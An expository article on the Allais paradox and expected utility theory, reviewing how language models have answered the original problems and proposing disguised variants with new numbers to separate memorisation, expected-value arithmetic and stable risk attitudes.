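# Testing Language Models on the Allais Problems: Famous Originals and Disguised Variants

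## The 1953 Allais problems and the axiom they test

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles for very large sums of money. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953) as a challenge to expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Many people make a combination of choices that the theory rules out. Researchers now put the same questions to language models to find out whether the models' choices come from a stable attitude to risk or from something else, such as memory of the textbook answer. Judging this requires knowing which answers the theory rules out and why.

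### The two pairs of gambles

Allais stated the prizes in French francs, 100 million and 500 million. American authors changed the currency but kept the five-to-one ratio. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, used $500,000 and $2.5 million, while Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, used $1 million and $5 million, now the familiar figures. In this canonical version, the first question is a choice between S1 and R1 and the second is a choice between S2 and R2, where S marks the safer option and R the riskier one.

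| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | $1.00 million |
| R1 | 10% | 89% | 1% | $1.39 million |
| S2 | 0% | 11% | 89% | $0.11 million |
| R2 | 10% | 0% | 90% | $0.50 million |

Each option is a lottery, or gamble, which is a list of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. A sure million counts as a lottery with only one outcome. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For R1 that is 0.10 × $5 million plus 0.89 × $1 million, or $1.39 million. An agent that cared only about expected value would choose R1 and then R2.

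Hardly anyone thinks that a rational agent has to maximize expected monetary value. Machina illustrates why with a game that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play once. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed valuing money by its usefulness to the person instead of by its amount. Expected utility is the probability-weighted sum of the utility u of each payoff, rather than of the payoffs themselves. The game is worth about $9 to a player who starts with $50,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

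Expected utility theory leaves the shape of u open, so people may differ in how much they want a second million after the first. But it requires each person's answers to different questions to be consistent with a single u.

### Why the two answers have to match

An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers S1 to R1 exactly when

u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.89 u(1M) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1M) from both sides leaves

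0.11 u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0).

The same agent prefers S2 to R2 exactly when

0.11 u(1M) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.90 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives the identical inequality. One condition therefore settles both questions. If it holds, the agent chooses S1 and S2, and if the opposite inequality holds, R1 and R2. No utility function can deliver S1 in the first question and R2 in the second.

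Rearranged, the condition is that u(1M) − u(0) must be more than ten times u(5M) − u(1M). The safe answers are therefore right for an agent who gains over ten times as much utility from the first million as from the next four million combined. This requirement is demanding but not absurd. Suppose two expected utility maximizers each own $50,000. The first person's utility is the logarithm of wealth, so the first million adds only about twice as much utility as the next four, and R1 and R2 are the better choices. The second person is more cautious, with a utility of minus one divided by wealth, which levels off quickly. For this person, the first million adds about 25 times as much utility as the next four, so S1 and S2 are better.

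Two questions with two options each allow four patterns of answers.

| Answers | Name | Consistent with expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Safe-safe | Yes |
| R1, R2 | Risky-risky | Yes |
| S1, R2 | Allais pattern | No |
| R1, S2 | Reverse pattern | No |

Neither R1 nor S1 is a mistake by itself, because only the combination of the two choices can violate the axiom. A test that marks R1 and R2 as "rational" because they have the higher expected value is testing for risk neutrality, which expected utility theory does not require. The Allais pattern made the problem famous because it is common among people, while the reverse pattern is much rarer.

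If the two sides of the inequality are exactly equal, the agent is indifferent and may answer either question either way without breaking any rule. The inconsistent patterns therefore count as violations only if the choices express real preferences. Allais and his opponents both assumed that they do.

### The independence axiom

The cancellation of the 89% terms reflects the independence axiom, under which a part shared by two gambles should not affect which one an agent prefers. Formally, for any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent finds p at least as good as q if and only if it finds a mixture of p (with probability α) and r (with probability 1 − α) at least as good as the same mixture with q in place of p.

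Machina explains the appeal of the rule with a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent chooses between p and q. The agent gets the chosen option if the coin lands heads and r if it lands tails. Since the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, it seems reasonable to choose as if the decision were simply between p and q.

To see where the coin is hidden in Allais's gambles, one needs an extra lottery, which Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, supplies. Let L pay $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Every option then splits into an 11% part and an 89% part:

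- S1 is an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of $1 million.
- R1 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $1 million.
- S2 is an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
- R2 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing.

In each question, both options give the same outcome with 89% probability, so the choice is between $1 million and L for the remaining 11%. Economists call this a common-consequence problem because its two pairs differ only in the outcome that both options share. That outcome is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

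The split also assumes that an 11% chance of playing L is the same as a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing. The probabilities match, but an agent might still care whether a gamble comes in one stage or two. Mongin points out that the Allais pattern could therefore come from a failure of independence, a failure of this assumption about compound gambles, or both. Most theorists have blamed independence, and Mongin suspects this is in large part because rival theories are easier to build if they keep the compound-gamble assumption. Either failure would count against expected utility theory, which needs both assumptions.

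### The common-ratio problem

A second type of problem tests the same axiom. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known version in 1979, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) restates it in dollars. The first choice is between S1, $3,000 for certain, and R1, an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between S2, a 25% chance of $3,000, and R2, a 20% chance of $4,000. Most people chose S1 over R1 and R2 over S2.

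The second pair of options divides both winning probabilities in the first pair by four, which is why economists speak of a common ratio. With u(0) set to zero, preferring S1 to R1 means that u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Preferring R2 to S2 means that 0.25 u(3,000) < 0.20 u(4,000). Multiplying by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 u(4,000), which contradicts the first inequality. The second question offers a 25% chance of facing the first question and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so the preference should be the same in both.

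Koch and colleagues, like many writers, also call this problem the Allais paradox, which can cause confusion when comparing results. An agent must be much more cautious to prefer the safer options in the million-dollar problem than in the common-ratio problem. In the common-ratio problem the expected values are close ($3,000 against $3,200, then $750 against $800), so a mildly cautious agent prefers the safer options. Suppose that an agent's utility is the square root of its winnings. It will choose S1 and S2 in the common-ratio problem, because the square root of 3,000 is about 54.8 and 0.8 times the square root of 4,000 is about 50.6. In the million-dollar problem the same agent will choose R1 and R2. An agent can therefore give safe answers on one problem and risky answers on the other while following a single utility function, though a tester might suspect inconsistency.

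### Allais's argument and Savage's reply

Mongin, drawing on the proceedings of a conference on risk held in Paris in May 1952, argues that Allais was challenging the claim that a rational person ought to follow expected utility theory. Textbooks usually present the paradox as evidence that the theory describes people badly, but most of its defenders at the conference had already given up on it as a description, and the dispute there was about whether it was rational to follow. Paul Samuelson, one of the most forceful defenders, called the theory "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave.

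Allais thought a rational person could choose S1 and R2. Under his abstract definition, a rational person orders the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they are available, and never prefers one gamble to another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff. A person can meet all three conditions and still make these choices. His opponents could reply that this definition was no less arbitrary than their axioms, so Allais also proposed observing the choices of people considered rational on other grounds. He held that very prudent people would choose S1 and R2, and he offered reasons for those choices.

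The simplest reason is certainty. S1 guarantees a fortune, which a prudent person may refuse to put at risk. In the second question nothing is guaranteed, so a person can reasonably choose the larger prize. Allais's other reason directly contradicts independence. He held that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so nobody should value them one at a time. On his view, the value of eleven chances in a hundred of winning a million depends on whether the other 89 also bring a million or bring nothing. Mongin concludes that these reasons clear the Allais pattern of the charge of irrationality but do not show that people who obey expected utility are the irrational ones.

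The most famous reply came from the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms were among those Allais was challenging. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, write that Allais asked Savage the two questions during a lunch break at the Paris conference. Savage chose S1 and R2, which contradicted his own theory.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, which first came out in 1954, Savage admits to still feeling the pull of those answers and explains why he gave one of them up. He imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. With the prizes converted to the canonical amounts, his scheme looks like this:

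| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| R1 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| S2 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| R2 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

If the draw produces any ticket from 12 to 100, the choice makes no difference in either question. Savage therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where the two questions are identical. He asked himself whether he would trade an outright gift for a 10-to-1 chance of the bigger prize, decided he would not, and switched from R2 to S2. In doing so, he wrote, "I have corrected an error." He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to his order for a new car because $93.85 seems trifling next to the price of the car, then realizes he would not pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

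The ticket argument required only that Savage's two answers agree. He settled on safe-safe because of his own taste, and someone more willing to take risks could have accepted the argument and changed the first answer to R1.

The argument also has a weak point, which the economist Ole Hagen found in 1972 and Mongin retells. The gambles specify only probabilities, not which tickets win, so R2's ten winning chances could just as well be on tickets 91 to 100. The probabilities stay the same, but removing the tickets on which the options agree no longer leaves two identical questions. Savage can answer that the arrangement of the tickets should not matter, and most people would probably agree, but a defender of Allais may reject this additional premise.

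Not everyone reacts to such arguments as Savage did. Machina cites three experiments in which people read arguments for and against the expected utility answers, and people did not predominantly shift toward those answers in any of them. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's reasoning was sound by his own standards, but that it does not justify behavioral scientists in treating other people's Allais choices as errors that need correcting.

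Koch and colleagues recently gave Allais's side a more formal defense by letting utility depend on what the rejected option would have paid as well as on what the agent receives. Losing a gamble hurts more if the agent could have had a sure $3,000, and an agent that gives this regret enough weight will choose S1 and R2 in the common-ratio problem. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms, including independence, once the description of an outcome covers both what happened and what would have happened. Savage had already warned that a theorist who keeps redescribing outcomes until every choice fits will have a theory that is true by definition. Still, the result means that the Allais pattern proves a violation only relative to a description of the outcomes, in this case the money alone.

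### What changes when the subject is a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a large body of writing, and further training shapes its output into the answers of an assistant. Contamination means that the training data contains a test item, its usual answer or a close variant. The canonical Allais problem has appeared in papers, textbooks and encyclopedia entries for seventy years, so it is about as exposed as a test item can be.

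A model that has learned this literature could repeat S1 and R2, the choices reported for most people, or the matching answers that Savage recommended. In either case, its choices would reveal little about its attitude to risk. A model that instead multiplies payoffs by probabilities and picks the larger sum will choose R1 and R2, and these two questions would not distinguish it from the person with $50,000 and a logarithmic utility function.

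## What models did on the original problems

Researchers have published only a few tests of language models on Allais's own questions or close copies of them, and the results disagree. An early GPT model gave the reverse of the human pattern. GPT-4 gave matching answers. Several later models, prompted to answer as particular survey respondents, reproduced the human error and exaggerated it. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the older results are no guide to current systems. They are still useful for seeing how many different processes can produce the same pair of answers.

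### Early results from GPT models

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a 2023 workshop paper, tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired, on the paradox. The model chose R1 and then S2. It became more cautious when the sure million was no longer available, whereas people who break the axiom usually become bolder.

A model that copied the usual human choices would have picked S1 and R2, and one that compared expected values would have picked R1 and R2, so neither explanation fits the choice of R1 and S2. A habit of picking the first or the second option could explain it, but only if the safer option changed places between the questions. Random noise could also explain it. The paper presents the result as a caution to developers who use language models to generate humanlike data or to assist people's decisions, and that caution holds whatever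 the cause.

GPT-4 did better. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, a paper from the Cognitive Science Society's conference, tested it on the common-consequence and common-ratio versions of the Allais paradox, and it passed both. It could have passed by choosing the safer option twice or the riskier option twice, and the interpretation of the result depends heavily on which it did.

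The same model failed the Ellsberg problem, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In its best-known version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Most choose red and then "black or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red, so no single set of probabilities supports both.

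Arithmetic explains this split more easily than memory does. The Allais problem gives every probability, so a model can multiply and compare, but the Ellsberg problem leaves out numbers needed for that calculation. The Ellsberg problem is also nearly as famous, so a model that passed only because it had read about decision paradoxes should have done about as well on both. Still, GPT-4 might have memorized the consistent answer to one problem and the typical human answer to the other.

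GPT-4 also succeeded on the Ellsberg problem once the prompt included high-level normative principles. A model that can follow a principle from its prompt can presumably follow one from its training data. Consistent choices would then show that the model has learned the theory, which is different from having an attitude to risk.

### A violation rate across four models

In 2025 Puutio and Do reported a much less favorable result. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a model they call GPT-Mini, and DeepSeek on four kinds of problem, collecting 1,600 completions. Allais-type lotteries tested independence, and the other three kinds tested consistency over time, sensitivity to wording, and cooperation in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The models violated independence 36% of the time on average, and the averages for the other three kinds of problem were between 32% and 34%. Puutio and Do conclude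 that the models' irrationality closely resembles that of people in the laboratory and that it comes from training models to predict the next token.

The 36% is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for counting violations. It takes a pair of answers to violate independence. If each completion contained both answers, counting is simple, but if each contained only one, the rate depends on how the answers were paired. The average also doesn't show whether the violations were mostly Allais patterns, mostly reverse patterns or an even mixture. A model that picked the riskier option at random 76% of the time on both questions would violate the axiom in 36% of pairs without reacting to the shared outcome.

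The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because two groups can have the same rate of violations for different reasons. A similar rate across four models also does not show whether next-token prediction caused the violations, since the training data for all four presumably included text about the same classic experiments.

### Digital twins on an Allais item

The most detailed figures come from digital twins, which are language models prompted with information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. These twins were based on 2,058 people in the United States, whom Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed in four waves for *Twin-2K-500*. The 500 questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments. The Allais item came from a 2008 article by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and each respondent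 saw only one of its two questions. Comparing the results with those of other Allais tests requires checking the item's payoffs in the public dataset, because how cautious someone must be to justify a safe answer depends on them.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six models to build digital twins of these respondents. They gave each model a fixed instruction to answer strictly from the person's profile. They report the shares that chose options A and D. The table below treats A as S1 and D as R2, because this is the usual lettering of the four gambles and the human majorities for both options fit it.

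| Respondents | Chose S1 | Chose R2 | Gap between S1 and S2 (points) | Agreement with the person | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.2% | 57.2% | +26.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 95.7% | 94.2% | +89.9 | 62.6% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.0% | 59.2% | +58.2 | 63.0% | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 91.2% | 44.7% | +35.8 | 59.4% | 0.025 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 100% | 85.1% | +85.1 | 62.7% | 0.024 |
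| Gemma-4-31B-it | 94.1% | 2.1% | −3.8 | 62.7% | 0.036 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 5.2% | −20.5 | 60.5% | 0.070 |

No person or twin answered both questions, so the Allais pattern can only appear as a difference between the two groups. If everyone maximized expected utility and the two groups had similar tastes, S1 and S2 would be equally popular. The gap column gives the share that chose S1 minus the share that chose S2. A positive gap is the group version of the Allais pattern.

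Four of the six models have a larger gap than the people they imitated. The gap is extreme for DeepSeek V3-0324. If its twins had answered both questions at these rates, at least 89.9% of them would have given the Allais pattern, compared with at least 26.4% of people. These larger gaps are unusual in Zhang and Ma's study, which generally found that twins show weaker biases than people and behave more like the rational agent of economic theory. For example, in a task where the best strategy is to bet on the likelier outcome every time, nearly all the twins did so, while only about a third of people did.

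The R2 shares for Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b look wrong, however, and may be the shares that chose S2. If about half of the respondents answered each question, Gemma's average agreement cannot exceed 60.0%, yet Zhang and Ma report 62.7%. On the first question, 94.1% of Gemma's twins and 69.2% of people chose S1, so at most 75.1% of twins could agree with their person. On the second, 2.1% and 57.2% chose R2, so at most 44.9% could agree. If 97.9% of Gemma's twins actually chose R2, agreement by chance alone would be 61.9%, close to the reported figure. For gpt-oss-120b the printed share is possible, but agreement by chance would be about 51% with that share and about 58% with the reversed one, which is closer to the reported 60.5%. If both entries are reversed, all six models have a larger gap than people do.

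Agreement of around 60% is no better than a forecaster could achieve without knowing anything about the individuals. Always guessing the majority answer, S1 on one question and R2 on the other, would be right 63.2% of the time, and none of the six models beat that. The correlations between twins and the people they imitated were also close to zero, ranging from 0.024 to 0.082.

The profiles were built from the survey questions outside the set of classic experiments, including measures of each person's risk aversion and loss aversion. Even with this information, the twins could not tell who would take the gamble. One yes-or-no choice is a crude measure of a person, and people do not always give the same answer twice. When Toubia and colleagues repeated the experiments in the last wave, respondents' new answers matched their old ones with an average accuracy of about 82% across 17 tasks. That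 leaves room for better predictions than the twins made, though the achievable accuracy for the Allais item alone could be lower than 82%.

### Five explanations of a consistent answer

If a current model answers the canonical problem with R1 and R2, its choices obey the axiom, but at least five processes could have produced them.

The model may be reciting the textbook rule that the two answers must match. It may be calculating expected values and picking the larger one each time. It may have a stable risk attitude, meaning that one utility function describes its choices here and on other gambles. It may be copying a remembered answer without applying any rule. Or it may habitually pick one position or label, such as the second option or the letter B.

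| Process | Answers to the million-dollar problem | Answers to the common-ratio problem |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | Either matching pair | Either matching pair |
| Expected-value arithmetic | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| Stable risk attitude | S1, S2 if extremely cautious, otherwise R1, R2 | S1, S2 if mildly cautious, otherwise R1, R2 |
| Remembered answer | Whichever pair the model learned | Whichever pair the model learned |
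| Position or label habit | A matching pair if the layout stays the same | A matching pair if the layout stays the same |

All five are compatible with R1 and R2 because of the canonical payoffs. In both pairs, the riskier option's expected value is so much higher that ordinary caution does not outweigh the difference.

Choosing R1 and R2 is consistent with a wide range of attitudes to risk. Consider an agent with utility u(x) = xᵃ, where an exponent a of 1 means pure expected value and smaller exponents mean more caution. The agent prefers S1 to R1 only if 0.11 > 0.10 × 5ᵃ, which requires an exponent below about 0.06. Every exponent from there up to 1 leads to R1 and R2. An agent with square-root utility therefore makes the same choices here as one that maximizes expected value, even though it would give up a good deal of expected value for safety on other gambles.

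The threshold is different in the common-ratio problem, which offers $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The agent prefers the certain $3,000 (S1) if 0.75ᵃ > 0.8, which holds for exponents below about 0.78. An agent with an exponent between 0.06 and 0.78 therefore takes the riskier options in the million-dollar problem and the safer ones in the common-ratio problem. An agent that only compares expected values takes the riskier option all four times. If GPT-4 did the same when it passed both problems, that would suggest it was calculating expected values, while safer answers on the common-ratio problem would be evidence against that. Memory would still be a possible explanation, because both problems are famous.

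There is some direct evidence that recent models choose by expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave seven models choices between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99.2% of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and in 2.6% when it was lower. The figures were 99.9% and 0.2% for GPT-5-nano, and 83.5% and 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exception was the older GPT-4o-mini, which took the gamble in 53.6% of trials when its expected value was lower. A model that follows expected value as closely as the first three would probably choose R1 and R2 even if it had not been trained on the literature on Allais, though the paper tested ordinary gambles and not the Allais ones.

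These figures do not rule out a stable risk attitude, because a slightly cautious agent would choose the option with the lower expected value only when the two are close. The trials with equal expected values are more informative. Every model except GPT-4o-mini took the gamble less than half the time in these trials, with rates from 14.0% to 38.1%. These rates look like mild caution, but a habit of picking the option in one position can also affect choices most when the expected values are equal.

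*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested for this habit by offering models two identical investment portfolios. On a measure where higher scores mean the model treated the two labels more evenly, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.836, Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. The bias appeared when the options were identical or nearly identical. The paper argues that it is harmless when they are exactly the same, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way.

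On the canonical Allais problem, then, a model that compares the options should rarely choose by position. Position is more likely to affect answers to the common-ratio problem, because its options have similar expected values. A model that answers without comparing the options could follow a label on any problem. Toubia and colleagues mention earlier work by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which the labels and order of multiple-choice options influenced models' answers too strongly. A tester who always lists the safer gamble first could therefore score a model as cautious and perfectly consistent when it is only picking the first option.

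### How recall can produce the human error

Contamination can improve or worsen a model's results. A model trained on text about the paradox may avoid it, but it may also repeat the usual human answer it has memorized, S1 and R2, which violates the axiom.

A test of the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, shows how this could look. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. If the models had acquired a general attachment to defaults, it should have appeared in both. The authors also note that when the literature made a clear prediction, the twins tended to behave as predicted.

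Zhang and Ma's Allais results fit the same account. S1 was chosen by 69.2% of people, but by between 91% and 100% of the twins for five of the six models. A model could turn a majority into near-unanimity by copying the typical answer, or by imagining a typical cautious person and answering for everyone on that basis. This item cannot distinguish the two. Expected-value arithmetic cannot explain the twins' answers to the first question, because R1 has the higher expected value.

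Models can also avoid a human error by recalling the correct answer. In an anchoring task, people see a high or low number before estimating how many countries Africa has, and their estimates shift toward that number. Twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. The effect of memory on a test therefore depends on whether the model has stored the correct answer, the usual human answer or both.

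In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put questions from the psychology literature to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, comparing older versions with newer ones and smaller with larger. Six questions concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs, such as how to update a probability. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers to the preference questions became more human-like and less rational by the standard of expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On the belief questions, answers became more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

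One of their examples, from Kahneman and Tversky, shows a human-like violation outside the Allais problem. People who have just received $1,000 choose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a sure $500. People who have just received $2,000 choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. The final amounts are the same in both questions, yet most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

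Bini and colleagues conjecture that the preference results come partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people like, and that the belief results come from more data and computing power. Both trends would also be expected if models were recalling published work. Publications usually give the correct answer to a belief question, but for a preference question they report what most people chose, often without a single correct answer because tastes may differ. A larger model that remembers more of this literature would therefore move toward both correct beliefs and human preferences.

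Bini and colleagues also gave the models that could read charts two tasks from recent economics experiments, where a remembered answer would be of little use. In one, the models forecast a random series. In the other, they decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price history. Larger models again gave more rational forecasts and more human-like investment decisions, so something besides memorized answers probably contributes to the trend, at least among models from 2023 and 2024.

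The counts are also weak evidence about the Allais problem itself, because they pool six different preference questions. A model can be more human-like across the set without choosing S1 and R2 on a common-consequence problem. A single changed answer moves a model's score by a sixth. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

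## Writing variants with new numbers, wording and settings

To find out which of the five explanations accounts for a model's consistent answers, a tester needs problems on which the explanations predict different choices, preferably ones the model has never read. A disguised variant changes the numbers, wording or setting of Allais's problem but keeps its logic. A look-alike problem resembles the original but has different logic, so choosing S1 and R2 breaks no axiom.

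### The general recipe

Each variant has a smaller payoff x, a larger payoff y, and two probabilities p and r that add up to less than 1. The riskier options pay y with probability p, and R1 pays nothing with probability r.

| Option | Chance of y | Chance of x | Chance of nothing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x |
| R1 | p | 1 − p − r | r | py + (1 − p − r)x |
| S2 | 0 | p + r | 1 − p − r | (p + r)x |
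| R2 | p | 0 | 1 − p | py |

The canonical problem has p = 0.10, r = 0.01, x = $1 million and y = $5 million.

The expected value of R1 minus that of S1 is py − (p + r)x, and so is the expected value of R2 minus that of S2. In the original problem, both differences are $500,000 − $110,000 = $390,000. Someone writing a new item can quickly check it by calculating both differences. If they are not equal, the item is not a common-consequence problem.

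Utilities cancel in the same way. With u(0) set to zero, an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers both safer options if (p + r)u(x) > p u(y), and both riskier ones if the inequality runs the other way. For an agent with utility xᵃ, the switch comes at the exponent

a* = ln(1 + r/p) / ln(y/x).

More cautious agents, with exponents below a*, choose S1 and S2. The canonical numbers put a* at about 0.06.

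The formula depends only on the ratios r/p and y/x, so a tester who preserves them can change every number in the problem without moving the threshold. With p = 0.30, r = 0.03, x = $700 and y = $3,500, it is still 0.06. The tester can also keep the probabilities and move the threshold by changing y. Expected values tie when y = (1 + r/p)x, which at Allais's probabilities means y = 1.1x. *Decision Theory in an Algebraic Setting* (2016) suggests sharpening the paradox by setting y only slightly above that point, on the grounds that anyone too cautious to gamble for five times x should also refuse to gamble for slightly more than x. This also helps in testing models. At y = $1.15 million, expected value favors the riskier options by only $5,000 and the threshold rises to about 0.68, so a moderately cautious agent and one that compares expected values give different answers.

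### Three worked items

The items below are illustrations and do not come from a published test.

| | $600 item | $560 item | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | $480 for certain | $480 for certain | $1 million for certain |
| R1 | 20% $600, 75% $480, 5% nothing | 20% $560, 75% $480, 5% nothing | 10% $1.05 million, 89% $1 million, 1% nothing |
| S2 | 25% $480, 75% nothing | 25% $480, 75% nothing | 11% $1 million, 89% nothing |
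| R2 | 20% $600, 80% nothing | 20% $560, 80% nothing | 10% $5 million, 90% nothing |
| R1 minus S1 (expected value) | $0 | −$8 | −$5,000 |
| R2 minus S2 (expected value) | $0 | −$8 | +$390,000 |

In the $600 item, both options in the first pair are worth $480 on average and both in the second are worth $120. Expected value therefore favors neither option in either pair, while any degree of caution leads to S1 and S2. A model that only compares expected values has to break the tie another way, perhaps by position, so the tester should present the options in both orders. Picking the safer option in both orders is some evidence of caution. But the item is poor for counting violations, because an agent that compares expected values is indifferent and may choose the safer option in one pair and the riskier one in the other.

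Lowering y to $560 makes the safer option better on average by $8 in both pairs, so R1 and R2 suit only a risk-seeking agent, with an exponent above about 1.45. A model that has stored "take the gamble both times" as the answer to Allais problems will answer wrongly, while one that works from the payoffs will switch to S1 and S2. This item cannot show whether a model chose the safer options through arithmetic or caution, because both favor them. Raising y to $640 distinguishes the two, because expected value then favors the gambles by $8, but any agent with an exponent below about 0.78 still chooses S1 and S2.

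The look-alike changes one number in the canonical problem. R1 now pays $1.05 million instead of $5 million at 10%, and the second pair is unchanged. Maximizing expected value means choosing S1 and then R2. A power utility function gives the same choices for any exponent between about 0.06 and 1.95, because R1 risks a million dollars for an extra $50,000, while R2 offers five times the prize for almost the same chance. Choosing S1 and R2 is therefore consistent with expected utility theory, since the two pairs no longer share the same gamble on $5 million.

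If expected value is the standard, a model that recites "the two answers must be consistent" is wrong here whichever matching pair it picks. Expected utility is a weaker standard, and it still allows an extremely cautious agent to choose S1 and S2. The tester can check whether such caution explains the model's answers, because the choice between S2 and R2 is exactly the one the model faced in the canonical problem. A model that chose R2 there and S2 here has given two different answers to the same question. Expected utility rules out only one pair altogether, R1 and S2, which would require $1.05 million to be worth more to the agent than $5 million.

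The table shows what each of the five explanations from the canonical problem predicts.

| Explanation | $600 item | $560 item | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | Either matching pair | Either matching pair | Either matching pair |
| Expected-value arithmetic | No prediction | S1, S2 | S1, R2 |
| Stable risk attitude | S1, S2 if at all cautious; R1, R2 if risk-seeking | S1, S2 unless strongly risk-seeking | S1, R2 unless extremely cautious or strongly risk-seeking |
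| Remembered answer | Whichever pair the model learned | Whichever pair the model learned | Whichever pair the model learned |
| Position or label habit | Matching if the layout stays the same, mixed if the safer option changes places | As for the $600 item | As for the $600 item |

Testers need more than one column. A model that has memorized the usual human answer, S1 and R2, gets the look-alike right, so on that item alone it would seem to reason carefully. The $560 item reveals the memorization, because S1 and R2 break the axiom there. The row for the textbook rule describes a model that applies the rule without checking whether it fits. A model that understands independence will notice that the look-alike is a different problem, and its answers will then depend on how it values the payoffs.

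### New numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem controls for the simplest kind of recall, in which familiar figures trigger a stored answer. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) did this in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which repeated a recent experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea with five models. In one condition, participants named the sure amount they considered equal in value to a draw from 100 boxes, some holding money and the rest empty. In the other, they received the average of all the boxes, so there was no risk. People in both conditions overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones. Horton and colleagues used 19 probabilities where Oprea had used four, and $50 where he had used $25. They argue that rote recall is unlikely to explain the models' regular answers, since memorized answers to the published questions would not cover the new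 ones.

They also point out that this argument is limited, because models were trained on decades of research on lotteries and may default to the standard response whatever the numbers are. They reply that the three more capable models mostly answered with expected values but moved toward the human pattern when the prompt told them they were "very bad at math". They add that they found no published result of this kind for a model to copy. This is a fair reply for Oprea's experiment, which became widely known only in 2024. It is harder to make for Allais, because two pairs of gambles, the first with a sure payoff and the second without, are recognizable at any stakes, and many texts explain how to answer them.

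Horton and colleagues compare two economics students. One has memorized that both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can't answer when the payoffs change, while the other has memorized the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to a new game. New numbers expose only the first kind of memorization. Horton and colleagues accept the second kind, because they want models that simulate people and a well-learned theory may help. It is a problem when testing for preferences, however, because a model that has learned to match its answers will match them at any values of x, y, p and r. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have mental states, suggests that a minor variation on a known task might itself reasonably count as contamination, and that ruling contamination out may require more substantial novelty.

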